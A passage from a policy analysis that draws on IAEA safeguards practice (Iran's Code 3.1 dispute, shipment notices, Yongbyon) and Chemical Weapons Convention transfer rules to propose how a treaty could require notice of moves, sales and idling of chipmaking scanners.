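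The IAEA replied that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. Iran's case was weak on this point, since it had agreed to the modified code and applied it for four years. Its case was stronger on whether it had breached the safeguards agreement itself. In 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its subsidiary arrangements, but that it was difficult to call this in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. The agreement's wording is broad, and the agency had accepted reports under the original code for about two decades.

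The argument began to matter in practice with the Fordow enrichment plant. In a letter of 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, which turned out to be inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their governments already knew about it. Iran said the plant would not operate until 2011, so its letter was more than a year early under the original code, but it was years late under the modified code.

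Iran said it decided to build at Fordow in the second half of 2007, after it had gone back to the original code. The IAEA had information from several sources that design work had begun in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified code applied. On the agency's reading of Article 39, either date put Iran in breach. On Iran's reading, whether it was in breach depended on when officials had privately decided to build. Satellite images could show when digging resumed, but not when officials chose to put centrifuges in the tunnels.

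The legal position has since become less favourable to Iran. In 2010 the Security Council required it to apply the modified code. Iran resumed applying the code under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped on 23 February 2021, when it abandoned its commitments under the deal. The IAEA's November 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, repeated the point about Article 39 and called Iran the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that was not applying the code. According to the IAEA Board, the Council's older resolutions came back into force in September 2025, though Iran calls their return null and void.

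The same report gives an example from Iran, whose atomic energy organisation announced on its website in 2023 that it had chosen sites for new reactors. The organisation's head said excavation for one of them would start within days. The IAEA received no early design information for any of the reactors. Inspectors knew about the decisions from the public statements, but without that information they could not check what Iran was building.

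On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, mainly over undeclared material and activities at other sites. That day Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors were due on 13 June, but the agency cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. Dawn reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, later said he did not know whether the plant was "simply an empty hall". Iran may have met the original 180-day rule if the plant was empty, but it had broken both versions of the rule if the plant already held uranium.

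Iran's argument in 2026 went well beyond Code 3.1. In a letter of 2 February it said that the attacks and continuing threats had made the normal application of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. On 18 February the agency offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at the site or elsewhere, such as the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

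Iran has a serious point about safety. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the danger, and it has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. The danger can justify postponing a visit to a bombed site, but it is a weaker reason for withholding documents that the agency had offered to read in Tehran. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution stressing that Iran could not suspend its agreement unilaterally and had a legal duty to apply the modified code (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)). In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026)).

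Despite this, in mid-November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and Iran had let nobody inspect it or see the design (CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Inspectors have had the notice for seventeen months and have learned little from it beyond the plant's existence.

### What would count as a decision for a scanner

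Fordow shows the weakness of a rule whose deadline runs from a decision. The problem is worse with companies, which seldom make a decision on a single day. A chipmaker may put the sale of a scanner in next year's budget, sound out buyers, sign a letter of intent and get its directors' approval months later. If the rule said only "as soon as the decision is taken", the company could choose which of these steps counted as the decision. The treaty should instead name particular documents and start the notification period when the first of them exists.

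A signed sale contract is the obvious trigger for notice of a transfer. It is dated, and an inspector can compare the buyer's copy with the seller's. If the sale then falls through, the seller can withdraw its notice. But the parties control the date. They could agree informally and sign on the morning the truck arrives, and a company that moves a machine between two of its own subsidiaries may not sign a contract until later. The rule would therefore need a backstop, such as a minimum number of days' notice before anyone starts to dismantle the scanner.

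When a scanner is due to cross a border, the national authority may already have the application for an export licence. Like Euratom's construction-licence application, it reaches the government before the event, and the exporter cannot lawfully ship without it. Sending a copy to the inspectorate would take the exporter almost no effort. But a licence may go unused, so somebody would still have to report the date of any actual shipment.

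A relocation within one country involves neither a sale nor an export licence, so the best evidence is probably the booking to dismantle and carry the machine. For an EUV scanner, ASML should also have a record of the date and destination. A local service firm or the operator's own staff might move a DUV scanner, and an operator who wanted to hide the move would use its own staff. Bookings also come late, when the company may already have been planning the move for months.

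The receiving fab has to prepare cleanroom space with suitable floors, power and cooling before it can install a scanner. The order for that work may come long before the delivery, and it identifies the destination, which a contract may not. Using the order as a trigger for notification would cause disputes, because fabs prepare space for many kinds of machine, sometimes before they know which ones they will buy. It would work better as evidence. An inspector who found a space with features that only a scanner needs, but no notice of a scanner on its way, would have good reason to ask questions.

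Scanners often fall idle without anyone deciding to idle them. Orders fall, and a scanner stands unused for a week, then for a month. For idling, the nuclear rule for small users is therefore a better model than the rule for plants. Universities, hospitals and companies that hold about a kilogram of nuclear material or less must report changes in their owner or operator, operating status or location within 30 days after the event. A scanner registry would record similar events. The IAEA accepts reports after the event because so little material is involved. By the same reasoning, a treaty might accept such reports for an old DUV scanner but not for an EUV machine.

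An operator can decide to restart an idled scanner and do so without signing a contract, getting a licence or moving the machine. If the fab needs outside engineers or parts, the service order has a date. Otherwise the only dated event is the restart itself, which the scanner's records should show. An inspector could check afterwards whether the operator gave notice before restarting, but might have no warning of the restart if no notice was sent.

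The nuclear notice periods can't be applied unchanged to scanners. A plant takes years to build and spends months in commissioning, so a wait of 200 days before the first material arrives may cost the operator little. At the €2,000 a minute used earlier for downtime, a scanner that stood idle for 200 days would cost its owner about €576 million, more than the price of any scanner ASML sells. Iran, which has one of the most closely watched nuclear programmes in the world, has declared 22 nuclear facilities, while ASML ships hundreds of DUV scanners a year. Seven stages of reporting for each machine would overwhelm the inspectorate. Two might be enough. The company would send a short notice when the first of the listed documents exists, then the serial number, addresses and dates once it has booked the move.

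The full questionnaire suits a fab better than a scanner. When a company builds a new fab, or sends a scanner to a building that has never held one, inspectors would want to know the layout, how many scanners the building can hold and what kind of chips it will make. They would also want to settle where their own equipment goes before the cleanroom is in use, for much the same reasons as the IAEA. The British definition of a repurposed plant could also help with upgrades, which reports of moves and idling don't cover. A treaty could list the changes that matter, such as converting a fab from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips or greatly increasing the number of wafers it can process, and ask for a report when the company decides on one.

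The parties should put the reporting duty in the treaty itself, because a government can later claim that a technical annex never bound it, as Iran's 2007 letter shows. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on such an annex. But the detailed reporting periods will need revision as scanners change, so they should go in an annex. The main text could say that the annex is binding, that no party can suspend it alone, and which deadline applies while the parties are arguing about a new one.

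Some governments and companies will hesitate to send the information. Attackers have bombed plants that Iran had declared, and a government that expected a war might see a list of its scanners as a list of targets. Chipmakers worry more about competitors. Even a small mistake in handling the information can cause trouble. In May 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages of the Fordow questionnaire to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the plant. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025) says that the agency returned the pages within a fortnight and that they did not compromise the plant's security, but Iran still barred the inspectors. A scanner treaty could let inspectors read floor plans at the national authority's office and take no copies. The notice would still have to include the address so that inspectors knew where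 to go.

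## Facility Attachments and the reporting of nuclear shipments and closed plants

Nuclear safeguards put the duty to report in one document and most of the deadlines in another. A third document, the Facility Attachment, adapts the rules to a single plant. Scanner rules would need the same flexibility, because a contract chipmaker runs its scanners day and night, while a research laboratory may use one for a few days a month. A rule that counted a scanner as idle after two weeks without wafers would suit the chipmaker but would repeatedly class the laboratory's scanner as idle during normal use.

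### Three layers of rules

The standard safeguards agreement follows the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text better known as INFCIRC/153. It requires each government to agree with the IAEA on Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical document that contains Code 3.1, and to try to bring them into force within 90 days of the agreement. The IAEA's template for them, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974, since revised in part), has a General Part, which applies throughout the country, and a Facility Attachment for each plant.

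The rule on missing material uses all three layers. The agreement requires a government to report without delay if it believes that more than a specified amount of nuclear material may be missing. The General Part defines "without delay" as within 72 hours, and the Facility Attachment sets the amount for each plant. The amount has to vary by plant because a fuel factory's figures never balance exactly, since uranium powder collects in pipes and filters where it is hard to measure, whereas a reactor holds its fuel in separate, numbered assemblies, and its operator should be able to account for every one.

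The attachment also specifies how often the plant takes a physical inventory, how long it keeps records, and whether it reports changes one by one or in a combined list. A government and the IAEA can change any of these terms by an exchange of notes, without amending the agreement. According to the IAEA's guidance, Subsidiary Arrangements do not need the approval of its Board of Governors.

The General Part can differ between countries too. The template requires a report on a significant alteration as soon as somebody decides on it. The American version, in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Subsidiary Arrangements Code 3.1*, allows up to 45 days after the decision. In Britain, the terms for coordinating inspections were to go into each Facility Attachment instead of the General Part (European Commission, 1979).

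Governments have a reason to finish these documents, because inspectors have wider access until they do. Until the Subsidiary Arrangements name a plant's "strategic points", the places where inspectors can gather the information they need, inspectors may go anywhere that the government's first report shows nuclear material. After that, routine inspections are limited to those points and the plant's records.

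### A shipment from packing to receipt

The advance-notice rules apply to shipments of more than one effective kilogram, a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to being usable in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If a fuel factory in Japan sells two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent to a power company in Mexico, the shipment is 2,000 × 0.04², or 3.2 effective kilograms, so the rules apply. The threshold is 625 kilograms at that enrichment, about 1.2 kilograms at 90 percent, which is suitable for weapons, and ten tonnes for natural uranium.

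The exporting government must also give notice of smaller loads to the same country if they add up to more than one effective kilogram within three months, so splitting the shipment would not avoid the rule.

The factory plans to start packing on 20 March 2028. The two governments have agreed that responsibility will pass when the ship reaches Mexico on 24 April. The power company receives the uranium two days later and plans to unpack it on 8 May.

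| Report | Deadline in the model texts | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's notice of the export | Must reach the IAEA two weeks before packing | 6 March |
| Mexico's notice of the import | Must reach the IAEA at least seven days before unpacking, and Mexico must send it by the day it takes responsibility | 24 April |
| Japan's inventory change report | Within 30 days after the end of the month of the change | 30 April |
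| Mexico's inventory change report | The same | 30 May |
| The IAEA's statement of transfers it could not match | Within three months after 30 June or 31 December | 30 September |

The export notice gives the material, the place it will leave from, the destination country, the date and place of packing, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point at which responsibility will pass. It is due two weeks before packing, rather than two weeks before departure, so that inspectors can check the uranium and, if they wish, seal the container. According to the IAEA glossary, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made a looser, voluntary promise to give at least ten days' notice before they export such material to other countries. Because that deadline depends on the export date, the container may already be closed when the notice arrives.

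Under the model agreement, the government sends the notice after the contract is signed and normally at least two weeks before packing. The rule suggested above for scanners is similar, with notice due when the contract is signed and no later than a minimum period before dismantling.

The IAEA must say immediately whether it intends to inspect and give at least 24 hours' warning of the visit. Under the agreement, no action the agency takes or plans in response to the notice may delay the transfer or the unpacking. If the normal notice period would cause a delay, the government can give shorter notice by telephone or telex and send the form afterwards. The draft AI treaty's rule for chips also sets 14 days, but it requires the sender to wait for approval. The nuclear rule gives inspectors a chance to inspect the shipment and leaves export licensing to governments.

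Such deadlines need careful wording. The IAEA's guidance for governments gives the import deadline as "not more than seven days" before unpacking, while the template uses "not later than". Read literally, the guidance would allow one day's notice but not a month's.

After the shipment, the IAEA checks that the material Japan reported as sent appears in Mexico's report. Each report gives the date and identifies the batch and the areas it left and entered. The two governments may report slightly different weights, because the factory and the power company measure the uranium separately. The IAEA calls this a shipper/receiver difference, and inspectors can investigate the cause.

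This comparison would be simpler for scanners, because a serial number involves no measurement error. However, a scanner could arrive with its serial number intact but its light source or a mirror missing, so the shipping and receiving reports should also list the main modules.

The half-yearly statement is slow. If material left Japan on 1 July and never appeared in a Mexican report, the statement might not reach either government until 31 March, nine months later. The IAEA can react sooner, since it would already have the export notice and be expecting one from Mexico. Even so, this schedule suits material that inspectors can seal and count on the way. An inspectorate for scanners could match the two reports automatically and ask about a missing one within days.

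If a shipment is harmlessly delayed, the government tells the IAEA as soon as possible and gives the new dates, if it knows them. If something unusual, including a "significant delay", suggests that material may have been lost in transit, the government must send a special report immediately, without the 72 hours allowed for losses inside a plant. The agreement does not define how many days make a delay significant. A scanner treaty could set a number for each type of journey, because a machine two days late by air is more worrying than one two days late by sea.

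When nuclear material goes to a country where it will not be under safeguards, the exporter must arrange for the recipient government to confirm the transfer with the IAEA within three months. This rule would be too weak for a scanner going to a country outside the treaty, since it would only confirm that the machine had been transferred.

Smaller exports need no advance notice but still appear in the monthly reports. The monthly reports also cover movements within a country between material balance areas, the accounting units into which operators divide their plants. Movements inside one area need no inventory change report, so how much an operator has to report depends largely on where the area boundaries are.

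### Closed-down and decommissioned plants

The IAEA glossary divides the end of a plant's life into stages that depend on what remains inside.

| Status | Nuclear material | Equipment | Nearest equivalent for a scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Still in the plant | Not operating, but could restart in a short time | An idled scanner in a working fab |
| Closed down | All removed | Permanently stopped, but not yet certified as removed or inoperable | A scanner left in a fab that has ceased production |
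| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | All removed | The IAEA has determined that the essential equipment is gone or inoperable | A scanner whose destruction inspectors have certified |

The "shut down" category covers both a reactor stopped for maintenance and one that will never run again but still contains fuel. It would be too broad for the scanner registry, which excludes routine servicing.

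A closed-down plant contains no declared uranium or plutonium to divert, but its equipment may still work, and somebody could bring in undeclared material. The IAEA therefore looks for undeclared production at declared plants as well as for missing material. Safeguards duties continue until the agency determines that a plant is decommissioned, as *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* explains, so an operator cannot end them by announcing that the plant has closed.

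As nuclear material leaves a plant, inspectors spend less time on inventories and more on changes to the building and on whether the equipment can still run, according to *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safeguards at Facilities that are Shutdown or Closed-Down* notes that the IAEA covers these plants in the same procedure it uses to check design information. Inspectors may also seal essential equipment, so that anyone who uses it has to break the seal. In 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals on nuclear material or critical equipment, according to an IAEA publication.

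A seal shows the next inspector that somebody has opened something, but it does not stop anyone from using a machine, so it is useful only if an inspector comes or the seal sends a signal. Under the 1972 text, a government gets at least a week's warning before inspectors visit to check a plant's design. In that time, an operator who had been secretly using a closed plant might be able to remove other evidence, but could not easily repair a well-made seal. The text also bars inspectors from operating any equipment, so they have to ask the operator to show whether a machine works.

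At the end of the closure process, the government sends the IAEA a final description of the plant. Inspectors confirm that no nuclear material remains and that the operator has removed the essential equipment or made it inoperable. The IAEA then stops its routine inspections and design checks there.

### The restart at Yongbyon

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon, which has made plutonium for its nuclear weapons, stopped in 2007 and appears to have restarted in 2013. IAEA inspectors were present for less than two years of the shutdown, and outsiders relied mainly on satellite images for the rest.

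North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007 under an agreement with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. Inspectors returned to confirm the shutdown and monitored it with seals and cameras. In November, American specialists began overseeing work to disable the plant. The measures, which included the slow job of unloading the fuel rods, were meant to take North Korea about a year to reverse. On 27 June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews.

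In the IAEA's terms, the reactor was shut down, not closed down, because some of its fuel was still inside. The monitoring also took place under a special arrangement, because North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and the agency could no longer check whether its seals were intact.

On 2 April 2013 North Korea announced through its state media that it would restart the reactor, but gave no date. Over the next few months, commercial satellite images showed work on a new cooling system. North Korea connected the reactor to a pump house it had built for a newer reactor nearby, and did not rebuild the tower. In early June, analysts writing for 38 North, a website that studies North Korea, thought the reactor might be ready in one or two months. A satellite image taken on 31 August, 151 days after the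 announcement, showed steam rising from a building next to the reactor hall. 38 North published the image on 11 September.

The IAEA was more cautious. In November its director general said that activity at the site was consistent with an effort to restart the reactor, but that the agency could not be certain without access. In 2014 the agency reported that it had seen steam and an outflow of cooling water since late August 2013, but it still could not confirm that the reactor was operating.

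When North Korea broke the seals and interfered with the cameras at Yongbyon in December 2002, inspectors were still there and knew at once. Monitoring gave other governments about two months' warning before the reactor restarted, but it did not give them a way to prevent the restart.

Outsiders had an advantage in 2013 because a reactor has to get rid of a great deal of heat, and a satellite can photograph the result. A scanner that restarts in a working fab leaves no comparable sign, because the building already uses power and cooling for hundreds of other machines. Without seals, records or a notice from the operator, outsiders might not know for months.

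Demolishing the cooling tower was a dramatic but weak measure, because North Korea found another way to cool the reactor. If a treaty ever required owners to disable scanners, it would be better for inspectors to remove a module that is slow to make and hard to replace, and to keep it under seal elsewhere. The manufacturers would know which modules qualify.

### An annex for each fab

A scanner treaty could adapt the Facility Attachment by giving each fab its own annex, agreed by the operator, the national authority and the inspectorate. The workload could be manageable, since the IAEA applies safeguards at more than 1,300 plants and other locations with a core group of about 275 inspectors who regularly visit sites. One annex could cover every scanner in a fab, and a standard text for each type of fab would leave only the details to negotiate.

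The annex would first define the fab's reporting areas. Moves inside one building already need no separate notice under the definitions used here. A company with several buildings on one site might send its scanners through a central repair hall every few years, and each trip there and back would count as a relocation. The annex could list the buildings and let the operator report these moves in a monthly statement. Under INFCIRC/153, inventory change reports come with notes on the plant's expected operations, which help the IAEA plan its visits. A fab could likewise include its schedule of moves with its statement, and inspectors could attend any move. Moves off the site would still need advance notification.

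The annex would also set the idle threshold, based on how the fab normally works. The research laboratory might have a longer threshold than the contract chipmaker. Operators could try to reset the idle count by running a single wafer just before the deadline. Adding up idle days over a longer period could prevent this, much as the nuclear rule adds up split shipments. A scanner unused for most of a quarter would then count as idle even if it had printed a few wafers.

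The annex would specify where inspectors put seals on each model of scanner. A fab may want to keep an idle scanner powered and at a steady temperature, so sealing the power supply could damage the machine or make it harder to restart. Sealing the opening where wafers enter would probably interfere less. Inspectors could also record the scanner's exposure count when they seal it and check the count again at the next visit. If staff had to break the seal because of a leak or a fire, they would report it within a fixed time. The nuclear limit of 72 hours is a reasonable starting point.

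To restart the scanner, the operator would send advance notification and the inspectorate would arrange to remove the seal. The agreement's ban on delaying shipments should also cover restarts, because a shortage of inspectors could otherwise stop a factory. If no inspector came by the agreed date, the operator could remove the seal itself, keep it for the inspectors and start production.

INFCIRC/153 lets a government ask for a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. A fab could use a similar arrangement for its most secret production line. Inspectors would count the scanners entering and leaving the area and check the seals on any idle ones, without studying the process.

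The main risk is that annexes would be too lenient. The IAEA is not allowed to share what it learns through safeguards with other governments. Under a similar rule, parties to a scanner treaty could not easily tell whether another country's fabs had obtained generous terms. The treaty should therefore set limits that no annex can loosen, such as a maximum idle threshold and a list of events that always need advance notification. The inspectorate could also publish the range of thresholds it has agreed, without naming the fabs. Until a fab had an annex, the strictest general rules and the widest inspection access would apply, giving the operator good reason to negotiate one quickly.

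## The Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day notice of transfers

A government that exports nuclear fuel must notify inspectors two weeks before packing, and the importing government can report later. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about the most dangerous substances it covers, requiring both governments to give notice at least 30 days before a transfer. The Convention took effect in April 1997, and both governments now report nearly every shipment. In the early years, the rule delayed supplies to laboratories that test shellfish for a deadly poison, and the parties had to change it.

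### Schedule 1 and the transfer rule

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that countries keep to the Convention. Its staff, the Technical Secretariat, receive the notices and carry out inspections.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 includes sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have been used as weapons and have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use. One of them, thiodiglycol, is used in some inks, but a weapons maker could also turn it into mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, including phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics.

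A country may keep Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and may never hold more than a tonne of them in total. These limits come from Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. Part VI also has rules for sending the chemicals abroad, which it allows only between parties and only for the same purposes:

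- both governments must notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer;
- the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third country;
- within 90 days of the end of each year, each government must declare the year's transfers, with the quantity, recipient and purpose of each.

The 30-day rule originally had no minimum quantity. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research does not have to declare itself to the OPCW, but if it sends a few milligrams abroad, the governments of both countries must report the transfer.

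IAEA inspectors can check and seal a nuclear shipment before it leaves. The chemical transfer rules give the Secretariat no such right, so it probably uses the 30 days mainly to compare the two governments' notices. If only one government has reported, the Secretariat can question the other while the sender still has the chemical.

The Convention gives inspectors longer to prepare for a new Schedule 1 production facility, which the government must describe at least 180 days before it starts work. The government must also agree on inspection procedures with the OPCW before the facility opens, and give 180 days' notice of planned changes to the description. The OPCW (2025) counted only 28 Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries at the end of 2024 and inspected 11 of them that year.

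Notice is due 180 days before operations start, so, as under the original nuclear Code 3.1, a country could build a facility before declaring it. This matters less for chemicals than for uranium enrichment, because the main facility a country may run cannot use a reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. A country could probably assemble equipment of that size in an existing laboratory well within 180 days.

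### Why companies must report earlier

Companies report to their national authority first, so their deadlines are earlier than the Convention's deadline for governments.

Suppose an American company wants to send 50 milligrams of ricin, a Schedule 1 toxin, to a cancer laboratory in Singapore on 1 June 2028.

| Who reports | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The American company | US Bureau of Industry and Security | 17 April 2028 |
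| The laboratory in Singapore | Singapore Customs | 17 April 2028 |
| Both governments | OPCW | 2 May 2028 |
| The laboratory again, to confirm the transfer | Singapore Customs | After the transfer |
| Both governments, in their annual declarations | OPCW | 31 March 2029 |

The US regulation *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires 45 days' notice. The company must give the chemical, quantity, planned date and purpose, and the street addresses of the exporter and importer. The Bureau then tells the company the date after which it may ship. The company also needs an export licence, and it can send the notice before or after applying for one.

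Singapore Customs' *Advanced Notification on Transfer of Schedule 1 Chemicals* sets the same 45-day deadline for imports and exports, so both countries give their officials 15 days to forward a notice. The American deadline for a new or altered production facility is 200 days, which leaves officials 20 days, the same margin as in the British nuclear draft.

Fifteen days is a long time to forward a notice that may be only one page long. American companies have to send the notices by fax, post or courier. The OPCW runs a secure electronic system for governments, but only 66 of the 193 parties had active users on it at the end of 2024. How long a company waits depends partly on how its government handles paperwork, and a scanner treaty could shorten the wait by making the forwarding automatic.

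Singapore also requires 14 days' notice before anyone transfers a Schedule 1 chemical within the country. The Convention and American law require a declared facility to report domestic shipments only in its annual declaration. The stricter rule is probably easy for Singapore to run because the country is small and few organisations there can hold such chemicals. The extra notice lets officials know where a chemical is during the year, instead of finding out the following March.

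Singapore's second notice, sent after the transfer, is just as useful, because a sender may postpone or cancel a shipment after announcing it. The American rules confirm shipments through an annual report, which would be too slow for scanners.

### Saxitoxin and the shellfish laboratories

Microscopic algae make saxitoxin, and shellfish that feed on the algae store it in their flesh. People who eat the shellfish can develop paralytic shellfish poisoning. Their lips and tongue usually go numb within an hour, and in severe cases they stop breathing, sometimes within two hours. There is no specific antidote.

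According to the OPCW's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014), the US Army first isolated a salt of saxitoxin in the 1950s and apparently loaded it into darts that soldiers could fire from a rifle. Some governments negotiating the Convention thought the toxin belonged in Schedule 2, but in 1992 the negotiators agreed on Schedule 1.

In the 1990s, food-safety laboratories needed purified saxitoxin to test shellfish for the toxin. The only internationally accepted test was to inject mice with an extract of the shellfish, and laboratories calibrated the test with saxitoxin of known strength. American and Canadian government agencies supplied the saxitoxin in very small amounts, and one supplier's standard unit contained 360 micrograms.

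Before the Convention, a laboratory could get a new supply of saxitoxin within days. Afterwards it could wait six to eight weeks, according to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), a report on a meeting of scientists and officials that September. The algae that produce the toxin bloom without warning, in red tides, and nobody can predict how long the shellfish will stay poisonous. More than 30 countries had programmes to monitor shellfish for the toxin. Thirteen of the scientists signed a statement that the 30-day period "puts at risk human lives". Exporters also needed the tests, because many buyers required a safety certificate.

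The 30-day rule accounts for just over four weeks of the delay. National deadlines probably added much of the rest, since a company that must report 45 days ahead waits almost six and a half weeks. A laboratory could have kept a reserve, but a long red tide might have used it up. The seminar's report did not discuss this option.

The parties agreed an exception that took effect on 31 October 1999. It covers shipments of 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes. Both governments must still notify the Secretariat of each shipment, but they may do so as late as the time of transfer, so the laboratory does not have to wait 30 days. The limit came from the scientists, who had said that shipments of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs.

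Five milligrams is enough for 13 of the 360-microgram units. Adults have died after swallowing as little as half a milligram, but five milligrams is very little for a weapon, and somebody who wanted a single gram would need 200 shipments. The exception has no yearly limit, unlike the nuclear export rule, which adds up smaller loads over three months. The Secretariat could add up the shipments itself from the notices, which the exception still requires.

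The exception did not solve every problem the scientists had raised. Some research, including work on antidotes, depended on radioactively labelled saxitoxin, and supplies had stopped for every country that could not purify its own. The seminar's report did not give the reason, but it was probably the ban on passing Schedule 1 chemicals to a third country, which the 1999 change left in place. A company that imported saxitoxin, labelled it and sold it abroad would break that ban however much notice it gave.

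The rule changed 13 months after the seminar, when laboratories had worked under the original for two and a half years. The parties can change the Convention's technical annexes more easily than its main text. Such changes take effect 180 days after the OPCW's director-general notifies governments that the parties have approved them, as the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains for a later change. If the same interval applied to saxitoxin, the parties had approved the change by early May 1999, and laboratories then waited another six months for it to take effect.

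Some countries took longer still to write the change into law. According to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), Finland was the first to report amending its legislation, with effect from the same day as the treaty change. More than three years later, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2003), was considering an ordinance to adopt the exception. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2018) updated its notice rules for certain saxitoxin exports in April 2018.

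National deadlines for these small shipments also remain earlier than the treaty's. American companies must give three days' notice and Singaporean companies five. Hong Kong requires traders, as a condition of the licence, to report the actual date and quantity on its Trade and Industry Department's *Notification on Transfer of 5 Milligrams or Less Saxitoxin for Medical/Diagnostic Purposes* (2015). These notice periods are all far shorter than the original 30 days, but a laboratory that needs saxitoxin by the next day still has to allow for them.

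### Schedules 2 and 3: yearly totals that do not match

After the end of the year, governments report to the OPCW how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical their countries imported and exported, and from or to which countries. The Secretariat then compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. Governments do not notify the OPCW before each shipment of these chemicals between parties.

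The exporting and importing countries' declarations usually disagree. The latest figures, in the OPCW's report on its work in 2024, are for 2023. Countries declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties, of which 807 were above the quantity that must be declared. The Secretariat found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 percent, involving 89 countries. Each "transfer" is evidently a yearly total rather than a single shipment, because the average is more than 350 tonnes.

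| | Schedule 1 | Schedules 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What governments report | Each transfer in advance, then all transfers in the annual declaration | Yearly totals, after the year ends |
| Transfers in the 2023 declarations | 29 | 807 above the declaration threshold |
| How the two sides compared | Both sides reported 28 | 240 showed no discrepancy |

Exporters' and importers' figures have matched poorly since the beginning. The OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000) found that they agreed in only about 10 percent of cases for 1998. About 30 percent agreed in 2023, though the two percentages may not be directly comparable because the earlier report did not mention a threshold.

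The OPCW's report on 2024 does not explain the discrepancies. There are several likely causes:

- *Different thresholds.* The UK has no minimum quantity for declaring these chemicals, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). Suppose a British company sells 40 half-tonne lots to buyers in a country that counts only purchases of a tonne or more. Britain would declare 20 tonnes and the other country none.
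- *Shipments at the end of the year.* A cargo that leaves port on 20 December and arrives in January may appear in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's for the next.
- *Customs records.* Customs officers sort goods by trade code, and one code may cover many chemicals. In 1999 the Secretariat began work on a database to match the Convention's chemicals to these codes. At a meeting in November 2024, national authorities discussed both transfer discrepancies and the role of customs, according to a separate note by the OPCW (2025).
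- *Late declarations.* Only 76 of the 102 governments that submitted annual declarations of past activities in 2024 met the deadline. Until a late one arrives, the Secretariat has only one side of each of that country's transfers.

These innocent causes make diversion hard to notice. If somebody diverted ten tonnes on the way to a customer, the two governments' figures would differ, just as they do for hundreds of honest transfers. The Secretariat follows up with governments about the discrepancies, but it cannot treat each one as a sign of cheating.

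The Schedule 1 record is much better, but the advance notices may not be the only reason. A government that handles one or two shipments a year can check each one closely, and officials have good reason to be careful with nerve agents. The comparison at least shows that governments can report reliably on individual shipments when there are few of them.

Only the receiving government reported the 29th Schedule 1 transfer. The OPCW did not say what the chemical was or why the sending government did not report it. If the Convention had required reports only from exporters, the Secretariat would have had no record of that transfer.

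### Reporting numbered machines from both sides

Serial numbers would remove most of the likely causes of these discrepancies. Scanner transfers need no minimum quantity for reporting, and a scanner in transit at the end of the year causes no discrepancy if each report has its own date.

The number of scanners also looks manageable. ASML's 374 DUV shipments in 2024 were about 13 times the number of Schedule 1 transfers in 2023, but less than half the number of Schedule 2 and 3 totals that the Secretariat compared. Resales, relocations and other manufacturers' machines would add to this. A scanner inspectorate could therefore match each machine, and should do so rather than rely on yearly totals as Schedules 2 and 3 do.

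Two-sided reporting would also cover the event that ASML is least able to detect, a sale in which the scanner stays where it is. The American chemical rules require the seller and the buyer of a declared facility to each report the sale, either beforehand or within 30 days afterwards. They must give the date and other details that the authorities need, such as whether the buyer has taken over the whole site and which company will file the next declaration. A scanner treaty could require the same of both parties to a sale or lease.

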